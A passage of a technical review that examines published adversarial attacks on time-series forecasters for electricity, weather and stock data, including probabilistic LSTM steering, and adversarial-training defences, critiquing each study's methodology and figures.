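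Perturbations computed on SegRNN also raised the other three models' squared error, by an average of 9.0% on ETT, 11.4% on Electricity and 4.2% on Traffic. FGSM with the random pick raised it by 5.9%, 6.3% and 2.4%. Perturbations computed on FreTS raised SegRNN's error by 9.2% on ETT and 12.9% on Electricity, nearly as much as those computed on SegRNN itself. Those computed on TimesNet raised it by only 3.6% and 4.2%.

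On Traffic, all three sets of transferred perturbations left SegRNN's error slightly below its clean value, but the clean value may be an unreliable baseline. A gradient-free attack that changed the other models' errors by less than 0.5% gave SegRNN an error of 0.668, 3.8% below the clean value, whichever model it targeted, possibly because the clean and attacked scores came from slightly different sets of windows. Relative to 0.668, the summed-gradient attack with full access raised the error by about 8% rather than 4%, and the transferred perturbations raised it too.

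### Why these are not yet results for an LSTM, or for a live attack

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) designed SegRNN to avoid the long chain of steps in an ordinary recurrent forecaster. It reads the window in segments, 48 values at a time in their experiments, so a 96-value window would take two recurrent steps where a standard LSTM takes 96. The number of steps affects how the gradient reaches old inputs. SegRNN uses a GRU cell rather than an LSTM cell, but according to Lin and colleagues, the cell hardly matters to the design.

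SegRNN also subtracts the last value of the window from every input and adds it back to the forecast. If an attacker raises all the inputs by the same amount, the forecast rises by exactly that amount, as it does for the repeat-yesterday rule. Changing only the last value also shifts the reference point for the whole forecast.

A live feed could carry the series that the attack of Su and colleagues produces, but nobody could compute it in real time. The gradient for the value at hour t includes windows that start as late as hour t, and the last of these covers inputs up to hour t + 95 and outcomes up to hour t + 191. The attacker therefore needs almost eight days of future data to decide how to alter the current reading. The reported damage is best read as an estimate of what a consistent attack could do if the attacker had that data.

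### Attacking while the data arrive

*Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019) set a stricter rule that the attacker sees only past data and can alter only future data. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also limited the number of attacks. Its attacker must succeed k times in a stream of n data points and cannot return to a point once it has passed. The method borrows from the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews applicants one by one and must accept or reject each on the spot.

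*INTARG*, from April 2026, applies a similar idea to power forecasts. Its attacker has access to a limited buffer of recent measurements and the forecaster's parameters, but cannot change the parameters or the training data. When a measurement arrives, the system drops the oldest value from the buffer and forecasts the next measurement. A second model gives a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next value with a chosen probability. The attacker compares the width of this interval with recent widths and acts if it is among the widest, for example the top 10%. It computes the perturbation with FGSM, BIM or a version of BIM with momentum.

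A wide interval means that the forecast is uncertain, but *INTARG* describes it as a sign of high confidence. Because the attack targets wide intervals, it strikes when the forecast is least certain, often at peaks in demand. This may still be a sensible time to attack, since errors at peaks can be costly, but the results should be read as attacks on uncertain forecasts rather than confident ones.

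The target was a CNN, tested on minute-by-minute data from the household that Mode and Hoque used and from 25 homes in Austin, Texas. With BIM and a budget of 0.05 in scaled units, the RMSE for the household was 0.280. A rival method that attacked about as often but ignored the intervals gave 0.129, so the reported 2.17-fold increase is the ratio between the two attacks. The largest such ratio on the Austin data was 2.42. Neither ratio measures the increase in error over clean forecasts.

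The scores also cover only the moments under attack, and *INTARG* gives no clean error for those moments. Its attacker chooses moments when the forecaster is unsure, so the error would be high even without an attack. In the FGSM results on the household data, tripling the budget from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the RMSE only from 0.253 to 0.297. A straight line through these points puts the clean error, at a budget of zero, at about 0.23. The same calculation gives about 0.06 for the rival attack. These estimates are crude, but they suggest that most of the gap between the two attacks came from choosing hard moments and very little from the perturbations.

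*INTARG* does not explain what its attacker uses in place of the unknown next value when computing the gradient. It also does not state whether an altered measurement stays altered in later windows, so the attack may not be time-consistent.

Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil deal with both problems in *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*. Their attacker can change only the newest value, by a fixed amount up or down, and can never revise it. To choose the change without gradients, the attacker first predicts the next value with a separate forecaster. They then run the target model with the newest value unchanged, raised and lowered, and pick the version whose forecast looks worst against their own prediction.

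The target, again a CNN, predicted how much capacity a mobile network would need. The researchers measured the damage with a cost function that penalises both shortages and waste. In Milan, changes of 10% of peak traffic multiplied the average cost by about 2.4, from 0.13 to 0.31. On a second dataset, it rose from 0.13 to 0.23. An attacker who knew the true next value could multiply the Milan cost by about 3.1, so knowing that value inflated the measured damage even here. The attack consistently did more harm than random changes of the same size.

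Miermont and colleagues simulated the attacker's forecaster by adding random noise to the true future value. They acknowledge that this gives an upper limit on what a forecaster of that accuracy could achieve. A real forecaster would probably miss the same surprises as the target model, which is when the attacker most needs to know the outcome.

This is a serious obstacle with prices. In the earlier example, where the attacker can shift the forecast by a tenth of its usual error, an attacker who knew the outcome in advance raised the squared error by 21%. An attacker who correctly guesses whether the outcome will be above or below the forecast 52% of the time, about the success rate of Döbelt's LSTM on its most confident picks, raises it by only 1.8%.

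An altered value also stays in the stream after the attack ends. In the Milan test, each value appeared in six windows. The damage was greatest in the first forecast, noticeable in the second, and faded after that. When the model was retrained on data altered with a budget of 20% of peak traffic, random changes raised its cost on clean data by 0.25, while changes chosen with the better simulated forecaster raised it by only 0.02. For a forecaster that retrains often, as many price models do, random noise may therefore do more lasting harm than a careful attack.

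### Changing a few values or keeping the shape

A perturbation that alters every value can give a smooth series a visible sawtooth pattern. Sparse attacks avoid this by altering only a few values. Su and colleagues describe an approach that computes a perturbation for the whole window, masks each time step in turn to measure its importance, and keeps only the changes at the most important steps. *Targeted Attacks on Time Series Forecasting* (2023) introduced nVITA, which needs no gradients. It starts with random choices of which values to alter and by how much, then repeatedly combines and mutates the most damaging ones.

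In *Learn from Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested nVITA on an LSTM, altering one value per window. They allowed a change of up to a fifth of the average gap between the highest and lowest values, apparently measured within each window. The table gives the LSTM's error as a ratio to the error from always predicting the average of the test data, so a score of 1 means the LSTM does no better than that constant prediction.

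| Data | Clean | One value altered | FGSM on all values |
|---|---|---|---|
| German electricity use | 0.557 | 0.790 (+42%) | 0.986 (+77%) |
| New Zealand temperatures | 0.322 | 0.469 (+46%) | 1.254 (+289%) |
| Dollar–yuan exchange rate | 0.061 | 0.062 (+2%) | 0.087 (+43%) |
| Oil-linked security | 0.051 | 0.052 (+2%) | 0.074 (+45%) |

Altering one value seriously damaged forecasts of electricity and temperature but barely affected those of the two financial series. This does not show that price forecasters in general resist sparse attacks. A forecaster that repeats the last price depends on a single value, so altering that value would increase its error as much as FGSM does. The LSTMs here took five or six input series, probably including opening, high, low and closing prices, which carry nearly the same information. If an LSTM spreads its weight across them, changing one would barely alter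 its forecast. Xiao and colleagues also capped the search at 60 rounds with 15 candidates, so it may have missed the most damaging value to alter.

A small network was also trained on 100 of these attacked windows to imitate nVITA without querying the target. It raised the LSTM's error on electricity to 0.659, well below the 0.790 that nVITA reached. On the financial series, it picked the same value to perturb as nVITA at most 20% of the time.

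An attack that alters one value per window may end up altering almost every value in the stream if it chooses a different value in each new window. Raising Monday's closing price by 1% also changes two returns, increasing Monday's by about one percentage point and lowering Tuesday's by about the same. To change Monday's return alone, the attacker would have to raise every later price as well.

An attack that alters fewer values can be just as easy to detect. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) tested a detector for energy forecasters that checks whether several smaller samples of the input are consistent with one another. When an attack altered only 40% of the time steps, the detector missed 1.0% of attacked inputs, slightly fewer than when the attack altered every time step. To do similar damage, the sparse attack had to make larger changes at each step it altered, so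 the samples differed more.

*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) describes an attack that leaves the target series untouched and alters a few of the other series that the model reads. In a market, this would mean attacking the forecast for one share by altering the prices of others.

Shape-preserving attacks alter the whole window but try to keep its pattern. One that Su and colleagues used for comparison replaces BIM's clipping step with a comparison of cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Cosine similarity works poorly on price levels. Raising every price in a window by 5% leaves it at exactly 1, though a sensible forecast would rise by 5% too. If a flat $100 share price is moved up and down by $1 on alternate days, the zigzag is conspicuous, but its similarity to the original is still 0.99995.

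## Steering a probabilistic LSTM on electricity and S&P 500 data

The attacks so far targeted models that output a single forecast for each future step. A probabilistic forecaster instead outputs a distribution over possible futures, which is useful for planning for peaks in demand or pricing an option. Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) published the first attack on such forecasters in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, and used it to steer LSTM forecasts of electricity use and S&P 500 share returns towards chosen values.

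### How the forecaster samples a path

Both of their models follow DeepAR, an LSTM forecaster that Amazon includes in its SageMaker toolkit. After the last step of the input window, the network converts its hidden state h into two numbers, the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution for the next value. The program draws a value from that distribution and feeds it back into the LSTM as if it were a real observation. The LSTM updates its hidden state and outputs a new μ and σ, and so on until the end of the forecast. Each draw has the form

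yᵢ = μ(hᵢ) + σ(hᵢ) · ηᵢ

where ηᵢ is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The full sequence of draws is one path. For stocks, the window holds 241 daily prices and the path covers the next 10 days. For electricity, the window holds 168 hours and the path covers the next 24.

A single path is mostly chance, so the program draws L paths, computes a quantity χ from each, and averages the results. For a stock, χ might be the ten-day return, the payoff of an option, or 1 if the price reaches a set limit and 0 otherwise. No simple formula gives the exact average, because every random draw passes through the LSTM's gates before the next draw. On the stock data, forecasts kept improving until L reached about 10,000, while the electricity model used 200 paths. Dang-Nhu and colleagues suspect that the low signal-to-noise ratio of financial data explains the difference.

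The attack looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖ + c · φ( average of χ, t )

where t is the attacker's target and φ measures the distance to it. A larger c puts more weight on reaching the target and less on keeping the perturbation small. For stocks, the researchers tried nine values of c, each ten times the last, and kept the best result within the budget. With such large gaps between values, the best permitted perturbation may have used much less than the full budget, so the results may understate what the budget allows.

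To minimise this expression, the attacker needs the gradient of the average with respect to the inputs. This is hard to compute because a random draw is just a number, with no gradient of its own. Training can avoid the problem by feeding the true past values back into the network instead of sampled ones, but an attack on a multi-step forecast has to deal with the sampling.

### Two ways to estimate the gradient

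Let q(y|x) be the probability density of path y given the input x. The score-function method moves the gradient inside the integral that defines the average:

∇ ∫ χ(y) q(y|x) dy = ∫ χ(y) ∇q(y|x) dy = ∫ χ(y) q(y|x) ∇log q(y|x) dy

The last step holds because ∇q = q ∇log q. The result is again an average over paths, so sampling can estimate it:

gradient ≈ (1/L) Σ χ(yˡ) ∇log q(yˡ|x)

For each path, ∇log q is the direction of input change that makes the path more likely, and χ sets that direction's weight.

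The reparametrisation method draws all the noise η first. With the noise fixed, the path is an ordinary function of the input, y = g(x, η), and has an ordinary gradient. The distribution of η doesn't depend on x, so the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

gradient ≈ (1/L) Σ ∇χ( g(x, ηˡ) )

A two-step example shows how differently the two methods behave. Suppose the last observed value is x = 4 and an invented forecaster draws

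y₁ = 0.5x + η₁, y₂ = 0.5y₁ + η₂

and reports the average of y₂. Substituting the first equation into the second gives y₂ = 0.25x + 0.5η₁ + η₂. The average is therefore 0.25x, or 1, and the correct gradient is 0.25. Reparametrisation gives exactly 0.25 for every path. For the score function, only the density of y₁ depends directly on x. Its logarithm contains the term −(y₁ − 0.5x)²/2, whose derivative with respect to x is 0.5(y₁ − 0.5x) = 0.5η₁. Each path therefore gives the estimate y₂ × 0.5η₁.

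| η₁ | η₂ | y₁ | y₂ | Score-function estimate | Reparametrisation estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1.0 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| −1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.48 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1.69 | 0.25 |

The score-function estimates average out to the true gradient, 0.25, but their standard deviation is 0.79. Averaging over 50 paths, the number Dang-Nhu and colleagues used for each gradient, leaves a standard error of 0.11. Reducing that error to a tenth of the true gradient would take 1,000 paths.

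Reparametrisation is less noisy because it uses the slopes of χ and of the network. The score function uses only the value of χ, so the slope has to be estimated by comparing χ across sampled paths. If every y₂ were 100 higher, the correct gradient would still be 0.25, but the standard deviation of the score-function estimate would rise from 0.79 to about 50. Subtracting a typical value of χ removes most of this extra noise. The formula that Dang-Nhu and colleagues give has no such correction, which may have worsened the score function's results, especially on the electricity data, where χ is the consumption itself rather than a return close to zero.

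In a real LSTM, the reparametrised gradient also varies from path to path, because the gates respond differently to different draws. *What to Do When Your Discrete Optimization Is the Size of a Neural Network?* (2024) notes that the variance of the reparametrised gradient has a limit set by the steepest slope of the function being averaged, while the score-function gradient can have very high variance when there are many random variables, such as the 24 in a 24-hour path. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) found the score-function gradient noisiest for quadratic functions, but the ranking can change for some sharply peaked or rapidly oscillating functions.

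Reparametrisation also needs a χ with a useful slope. If χ jumps from 0 to 1 when the price reaches a limit, its slope is zero almost everywhere, so only the score-function estimator gives a usable gradient.

### A budget scaled by price

For stocks, Dang-Nhu and colleagues divide each change by the price it alters:

‖δ‖ₓ = √( Σ (δᵢ / xᵢ)² )

A given budget therefore allows the same percentage changes to a $10 share as to a $1,000 share. With a budget of 0.016, the attacker can move one price by 1.6%, ten prices by 0.51% each or 100 prices by 0.16% each.

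| Data | Budget | If one value changes | If all values change equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks (241 prices) | 0.01 | 1% | 0.06% |
| Stocks (241 prices) | 0.016 | 1.6% | 0.10% |
| Stocks (241 prices) | 0.1 | 10% | 0.64% |
| Electricity (168 hours) | 1.0 | 100% | 7.7% |

The stock model converts prices to daily returns, so the effect of a perturbation depends on its pattern as well as its size. Raising all 241 prices by 0.64% leaves every return unchanged. Raising and lowering them by 0.64% on alternate days changes each return by about 1.3 percentage points, which would be easy to notice in a share that usually moves by 2% a day. At a perturbation budget of 0.016, the same alternating pattern changes each return by only about 0.2 points.

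### Electricity: a forecast 20% too low

The electricity data cover 370 households from 2011 to 2014. The attacker used 2,590 windows from September 2014 and tried to change the forecast for the 18th hour of the next day. The goal was a forecast 50% above or 50% below the model's own average forecast, so the attacker did not need to know the future.

With a budget of 1.0, the reparametrised attack lowered the forecast by at least 20% for 70% of samples. With a budget of 0.8, the median forecast fell by 20% when the attacker tried to lower it but rose by only about 15% when the attacker tried to raise it. Dang-Nhu and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the dataset. The score-function attack lowered forecasts by less. In the examples they plot, the attacked forecast stays close to the original for the first few hours and then drops well below it, so someone checking only those hours might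 not notice the attack.

They compare their two gradient methods with each other but not with random noise or a simple forecasting rule. One such rule would forecast each hour as the average of the same hour on the past seven days. If the budget is relative to each value, as it is for stocks, an attacker with a budget of 1.0 could lower those seven values, and therefore the forecast, by 38%. Random changes spread over all 168 hours would typically move the forecast by only 3%. The choice of perturbation therefore matters a great deal, but a 20% drop doesn't show that the LSTM is more fragile than the simple average.

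### S&P 500: reversing a buy or sell signal

The stock data cover 1990 to 2000. For each test year from 1993 to 2000, Dang-Nhu and colleagues trained four LSTMs, each with one layer of 25 units, on the preceding three years. They chose this period because earlier work had found unusually high trading returns in it, so the results without attacks are weak evidence about later markets.

In the first experiment, the model labels each stock as buy, sell or uncertain. It averages the ten-day returns of 10,000 sampled paths and computes a 95% confidence interval for that average. The label is buy if the whole interval lies above a threshold τ, sell if it all lies below τ, and uncertain otherwise. The interval measures only the error from sampling a limited number of paths, not the uncertainty about the stock's return. With a million paths, almost every stock would be labeled buy or sell, even though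 its future return would be just as uncertain.

The attacker sets a target three percentage points above τ to produce a buy signal or three points below it to produce a sell signal, and doesn't need to know the stock's future return to do so. The threshold τ is the average true return over all stocks, which nobody could know in advance, but a past average could replace it without changing how the attack works.

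The attack succeeded on 90% of test inputs with a budget of 0.1, according to the conference slides of Dang-Nhu and colleagues. Reparametrisation succeeded in 16% more cases than the score function at that budget. In a variant, the model forecast the five-day return assuming that the price would be 0.08% higher after ten days, and weighted each path by how well it fitted that assumption. The attack then succeeded about 80% of the time.

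The clean forecasts probably lie close together, which makes a high success rate less surprising. For the trading experiment, Dang-Nhu and colleagues multiplied true returns by 0.1 to bring them into the range of the model's forecasts. If true ten-day returns have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, the forecasts would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and a shift of one or two points would reverse most labels.

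The definition of the return may also matter. It divides the forecast price by the last known price, but the paper doesn't state whether an attack on the last price also changes the divisor. If the divisor stays at the true price, raising the last price by 1% raises the forecast return by about one percentage point, whatever the LSTM has learned. This effect disappears if the divisor changes too.

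### S&P 500: a trading strategy and an attacker who knows the outcome

The second experiment attacks a strategy that buys the ten stocks with the highest forecast ten-day returns and bets against the ten with the lowest. Without an attack, the probabilistic LSTM earned 0.96% per ten-day trade and an ordinary LSTM earned 0.97%, so forecasting a distribution did not increase profit here. Dang-Nhu and colleagues do not mention trading costs.

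For each stock, the attacker's target is

t = τ − α · ( true future return − τ ), with α = 0.1

Suppose τ is 1%. A stock that will gain 11% gets a target of 0%, and one that will lose 9% gets a target of 2%. If the attack reaches these targets, the strategy bets against the first stock and buys the second. If the attack reaches the target for every stock, the forecasts rank all stocks in the reverse of their true order.

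Because this attack uses the true returns, it would cause large trading losses with any model it can steer, even one with no forecasting skill. If the ten-day returns of 500 stocks are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, the best ten will beat the worst ten by about 34 points on average. An attacker without foresight could use the model's clean forecast in place of the true return to reverse its ranking, which would turn an average gain of 0.96% into a loss of about the same size. Dang-Nhu and colleagues did not report this version, so their trading losses reflect the attacker's knowledge of future returns as well as the weakness of the LSTM.

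In both stock experiments, the attack began to work on some samples at a perturbation budget of about 0.01. A budget of 0.016 was enough to make the trading strategy lose money.

The paper presents the attack as market manipulation by a trader who buys and sells to move the price. But its attacker can change all 241 past prices, and trading today cannot change last month's closing prices. The experiment also keeps future prices fixed, although real trades might affect them. Tampering with the data feed would be closer to what the experiment tests, but the perturbations are not time-consistent.

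### Are the two budgets comparable?

The electricity budget of 1.0 is 100 times the 0.01 at which effects began on stocks, but this ratio is meaningful only if both budgets use the same norm. Dang-Nhu and colleagues define a relative norm, scaled by price, for stocks and do not restate a norm for electricity. In *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022), Yoon, Park and colleagues proposed a defence that averages forecasts over noisy copies of the input. They used the relative norm on several datasets, including electricity, and said they were following Dang-Nhu and colleagues, whose electricity experiment therefore probably used it too. If that experiment instead used a plain Euclidean norm on the model's inputs, the budget would be of similar size, because the model first divides each window by its average.

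Even with the same norm, the results do not show that the stock model is 100 times as fragile. The stock attack first succeeded on some samples at 0.01, while the electricity attack produced a large error on most samples at 1.0. The required shifts also differ, because a few percentage points of return can reverse a trade, while the electricity attacker aimed to change consumption by half. Household electricity use can easily double within a day, so a 7.7% change in an hourly reading may be harder to notice than a much smaller change in a share price.

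### Later targeted attacks

*Fre-CW*, from August 2025, also optimises the perturbation directly instead of following the sign of the gradient. It adds a loss based on the Fourier transform, which rewrites a series as a sum of waves of different frequencies. One part of this loss is meant to make the attack less visible by keeping the frequencies of the altered input close to those of the original. The other part brings the frequencies of the forecast closer to those of the target. The paper's equation for this second part compares the attacked forecast with the clean forecast instead of the target, which would discourage the attack from changing the forecast. The printed algorithm uses the target and is probably the version that produced the results.

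The tests covered PatchTST, which uses attention, and the linear model DLinear, but no LSTM. They used six weather, electricity and electrical transformer datasets, with an attack budget of 0.25 in normalised units. The table shows the mean absolute error between PatchTST's forecasts and the attacker's target, so a lower number means a more successful attack. ETTh1 and ETTh2 contain hourly electrical transformer data.

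| Data | No attack | PGD | Direct optimisation | With frequency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.420 | 0.357 | 0.349 | 0.340 |
| ETTh2 | 0.357 | 0.294 | 0.263 | 0.250 |
| Weather | 0.216 | 0.125 | 0.093 | 0.086 |
| Electricity | 0.247 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.154 |

Across both models and all six datasets, the frequency loss reduced the distance by only 0.001 to 0.016. The researchers chose its weight from four values without explaining how. If they picked the value that did best on the test data, that could account for part of the gain. In an untargeted test on ETTh1, plain PGD raised the error from 0.405 to 0.531, more than Fre-CW, which raised it to 0.498.

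The target is also very close to the truth, because it is the true future series with 10% of each value's size added. The attacker must therefore know the future, and correcting the model's ordinary errors also brings the forecast closer to the target. On ETTh2, the clean forecast was 0.336 from the truth, and the attacked forecast was 0.250 from the target. If the normalised values have an average size of about 0.8, the target is about 0.08 from the truth, and the attacked forecast was at most about 0.33 from the truth. The attack was counted as a success, but it may have made the forecast slightly more accurate.

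Building the target from the model's own forecast avoids this problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, did this for six large forecasters, including Chronos and Moirai, that can predict new series without further training. Their attacks tried to scale the forecast, flip it, add a steady drift to it or shift it by a few steps. Small perturbations could reverse the forecast trend, and the most recent inputs tended to be the most vulnerable. Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, designed attacks on the slope of stock forecasts.

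Zhang and colleagues used data from fields such as energy, weather and sales, not share prices. Their attack budget would also need care if applied to prices, because they multiply ε by the variance of the input rather than its standard deviation. Quoting a share in cents instead of dollars multiplies its price by 100 but its variance by 10,000, so the attacker could make changes 100 times as large relative to the price unless the prices are rescaled first.

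## Adversarial training on weather, power and machine data

The standard defence against these attacks is adversarial training, in which the forecaster trains on perturbed inputs and learns to forecast correctly from them. Studies on weather, power and machine data report that this greatly reduces an LSTM's error under attack. But most of these results come from tests with perturbations computed on the undefended model, and a retrained model can resist those and still fail against new ones computed on the retrained model itself.

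### Training against the current model

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss under the worst permitted perturbation of each window:

minimise over θ: average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Loss( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

For an LSTM, the training loop runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of input windows with their true future values.
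2. Perturb each window with PGD, using the gradients of the current LSTM.
3. Update the weights so that forecasts from the perturbed windows come closer to the true future values.
4. Take the next batch and compute new perturbations with the updated weights.

PGD only approximates the inner maximum, which is the highest loss that an allowed perturbation can cause. For a piecewise-linear network, a solver can find this maximum exactly. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) did this for electricity demand. In that study, adversarial training more than halved the error on attacked samples and raised the percentage error on clean ones by only 1%. The same exact search doesn't work for an LSTM because its gates are curved functions.

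The inner loop also slows training. Five PGD steps add five passes through the network to each weight update, so training takes about six times as much computation. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025) reports a combination of defences that needed 29.37% of the training time of PGD-based adversarial training on a convolutional classifier.

A small example shows why the defence can reduce accuracy on clean data. Suppose yesterday's value x is +1 or −1, today's value is x plus a random +1 or −1, and the forecast is ŷ = w·x. An attacker who can change x by up to 0.5 can move the forecast by up to 0.5w.

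| Training | Weight w | Clean RMSE | RMSE under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Adversarial | 0.4 | 1.17 | 1.34 |

Adversarial training makes the forecast depend less on yesterday's value. An attacker can then do less damage, but the forecast also uses less of the real information in that value.

### Retraining on a fixed set of attacked samples

A method that uses less computation attacks the trained model once, adds the perturbed windows to the training data and trains a new model. It does not recompute the perturbations as the new model's weights change.

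Suppose two meters record the same load and a model uses only meter A. FGSM changes only A, because the gradient with respect to B is zero. A new model trained on these samples can learn to use B instead. The old perturbations then have no effect on the new model, but an attacker who recomputes them will change B and do as much damage as before.

The perturbations also reveal information about the true value, because FGSM pushes the first model's forecast away from it. A new model can learn to detect the direction of the push and infer whether the true value is above or below the old forecast. Perturbations from a real attacker who doesn't know the outcome would not reveal this.

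Testing a defence properly therefore means computing new perturbations on the defended model.

### Seven networks on weather, power and hurricane data

*On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models through Adversarial Attack and Defense* (Galib and Bashyal, 2023) compares an LSTM, a stacked LSTM, a GRU, a plain recurrent network, a CNN and two CNN-LSTM hybrids. Each network read 23 values and predicted the 24th. The table shows the LSTM's RMSE under each attack, before and after adversarial training.

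| Series | Clean, before | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.03 | 0.09 → 0.03 | 0.09 → 0.06 | 0.06 → 0.04 |
| Power consumption | 0.03 | 0.26 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.04 | 0.18 → 0.08 |
| Humidity | 0.04 | 0.13 → 0.08 | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.12 → 0.08 |
| Wind speed | 0.04 | 0.12 → 0.06 | 0.12 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.06 |
| Hurricane intensity | 0.21 | 0.30 → 0.29 | 0.27 → 0.26 | 0.28 → 0.30 |

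The defence seems to work well on power consumption and hardly at all on hurricanes. But Galib and Bashyal tested the defended networks on data they had perturbed to attack the undefended ones. They describe their training as min-max, so they may have updated the perturbations during training, but not for the test. The error figures after training are therefore probably too low, and an attacker with access to the defended LSTM could cause larger errors.

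A side experiment on classifying eye state from brain recordings raises the same doubt. One of the hybrids was 79% accurate on clean data and 61% accurate under FGSM. After adversarial training, it was 81% accurate on the same attacked data. It may have gained from the extra training, the clue in the perturbations, or both.

The comparison between attacks also looks uneven. On power consumption, one step of FGSM did far more damage than five steps of BIM or PGD. Galib and Bashyal suggest that BIM is weak because it starts from the original input, but FGSM starts there too. They tuned the budget (0.1 to 0.3) and step size (0.1 to 0.2) separately for each attack and model, so FGSM may have had a larger budget.

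They conclude that networks recover least well from PGD. For the LSTM, however, adversarial training removed the smallest share of the added error under BIM on three of the five series: temperature, humidity and wind speed. They did not test the defended networks against stronger attacks. They also do not report those networks' error on clean data, so it is unknown whether the defence makes ordinary forecasts less accurate.

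### Household power and failing hard disks

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting for Smart and Connected Infrastructures* (2024), Krishan, Mohapatra and colleagues used the same household electricity data as Mode and Hoque, but averaged it by day instead of by hour. They attacked a trained LSTM at five perturbation budgets, added all the perturbed copies to the training data and trained a new LSTM. The table shows its RMSE on a scale from 0 to 1.

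| Budget | FGSM, original | FGSM, retrained | BIM, original | BIM, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.117 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 0.086 |
| 0.10 | 0.174 | 0.084 | 0.203 | 0.092 |
| 0.15 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.287 | 0.097 |
| 0.20 | 0.304 | 0.089 | 0.378 | 0.103 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.093 | 0.458 | 0.107 |

Clean accuracy barely suffered. The RMSE was 0.0764 before the defence, 0.0761 after retraining on FGSM samples and 0.0802 after retraining on BIM samples.

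The paper's headline figure is a 72.41% reduction in error. This matches the drop from the original model's average error under BIM, 0.291, to the retrained model's error on clean data, 0.0802. If the retrained model's average error on attacked data, 0.097, is used instead, the reduction is 67%.

Krishan and colleagues do not report recomputing the attack on the retrained LSTM, and their defence algorithm attacks only the original model. At a budget of 0.25, an attacker can change every input by a quarter of its range, yet FGSM raised the retrained model's error only from 0.076 to 0.093. Either perturbations computed for the original model were less effective against the retrained one, or the retrained model's forecasts depended little on most of its inputs. A nearly constant forecast could have had a similar clean error if daily use varied little in the test months. Recomputing the attack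 on the retrained model would show which explanation is right.

The model is also an odd test of an LSTM, because its window holds a single day. It starts with an empty memory and takes one step, so the forget gate has nothing to keep or discard. The model did much worse with longer windows, with a test RMSE of 0.32 for three days and 0.55 for fifteen. A fault in the set-up seems a more likely cause than the LSTM's difficulty with long sequences, which Krishan and colleagues partly blame. Three days is not a long sequence, and the plotted test values lie between roughly 0.1 and 0.5, so always predicting 0.3 would give an RMSE of at most about 0.2.

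They also present their attacks as much more severe than those of Mode and Hoque, because FGSM at a budget of 0.2 raised the error by 298%, compared with 12.3% in Mode and Hoque's work. The difference is probably mostly due to their model's small error on clean data. The 298% increase implies that FGSM typically moved the forecast by 0.23 to 0.29, while a forecast that repeats yesterday's value would have moved by 0.2.

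BIM's advantage over FGSM may simply come from making larger changes to the input. In the printed algorithm, each step clips relative to the previous step instead of the original input, so BIM can exceed its budget by up to 20%, changing an input by 0.06 when the nominal budget is 0.05. Linear interpolation between the FGSM results gives an error of 0.128 at a budget of 0.06, almost the same as BIM's 0.129.

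The second experiment predicted how many days remained before a hard disk failed, using five days of the disk's sensor readings. On clean data, the original LSTM had an RMSE of 0.0715 days. Krishan and colleagues describe this model as inherently robust to budgets up to 0.2. However, the sensor readings ran from 0 to 255, so 0.2 is less than 0.1% of the range. At a budget of 11, or 4.3% of the range, BIM raised the RMSE to 0.361 days.

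After retraining on BIM samples, the model's error was 0.013 at every budget from 3 to 11, about the same as on clean data. That is less than a fifth of the original model's error without an attack. This model, too, may have learned to ignore its inputs. The target counts down the last five days of each disk's life, so if every window covers the same five days, the correct answer is always the same countdown.

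Krishan and colleagues also tried a defence that perturbs the gradients used to update the network's weights, rather than the inputs. On the electricity data, it kept the error between 0.098 and 0.105 under FGSM attack. On the hard-disk data, it did slightly worse than no defence when the FGSM budget was smallest.

More recent work from the same laboratory uses a moving-target defence, in which the defender keeps several randomised copies of a model so that the attacker can't be sure which one will make the forecast. *MorphStrata* (Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) creates the copies by perturbing selected layers. On weather and electricity data, its Transformer forecasters were about as robust as those using an earlier moving-target defence, with little extra overhead. An attacker might still find perturbations that harm most of the copies at once.

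### Wind power: a small gain for the LSTM, a large one for the CNN

Heinrich and colleagues give better evidence, because they recomputed the perturbations at every training iteration. They trained only on perturbed windows and used 100 PGD steps, after finding that doubling the number did not make the attack more successful. They describe PGD as following the gradients of the model under attack, so each defended network should have faced perturbations computed from its own gradients.

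The LSTM predicted the output of individual Australian wind farms for the next eight hours, using the past 12 hours of output and a wind-speed forecast. The CNN predicted wind power for the whole of Germany from weather maps. The attacker could change each wind speed by up to about 0.5 metres per second. The table shows RMSE as a percentage of installed capacity.

| Test | LSTM, ordinary training | LSTM, adversarial training | CNN, ordinary training | CNN, adversarial training |
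|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.90 | 13.24 | 5.24 | 6.22 |
| Random noise, worst of 100 tries | 13.01 | 13.29 | 5.22 | 6.21 |
| PGD | 15.30 | 14.99 | 46.18 | 7.77 |

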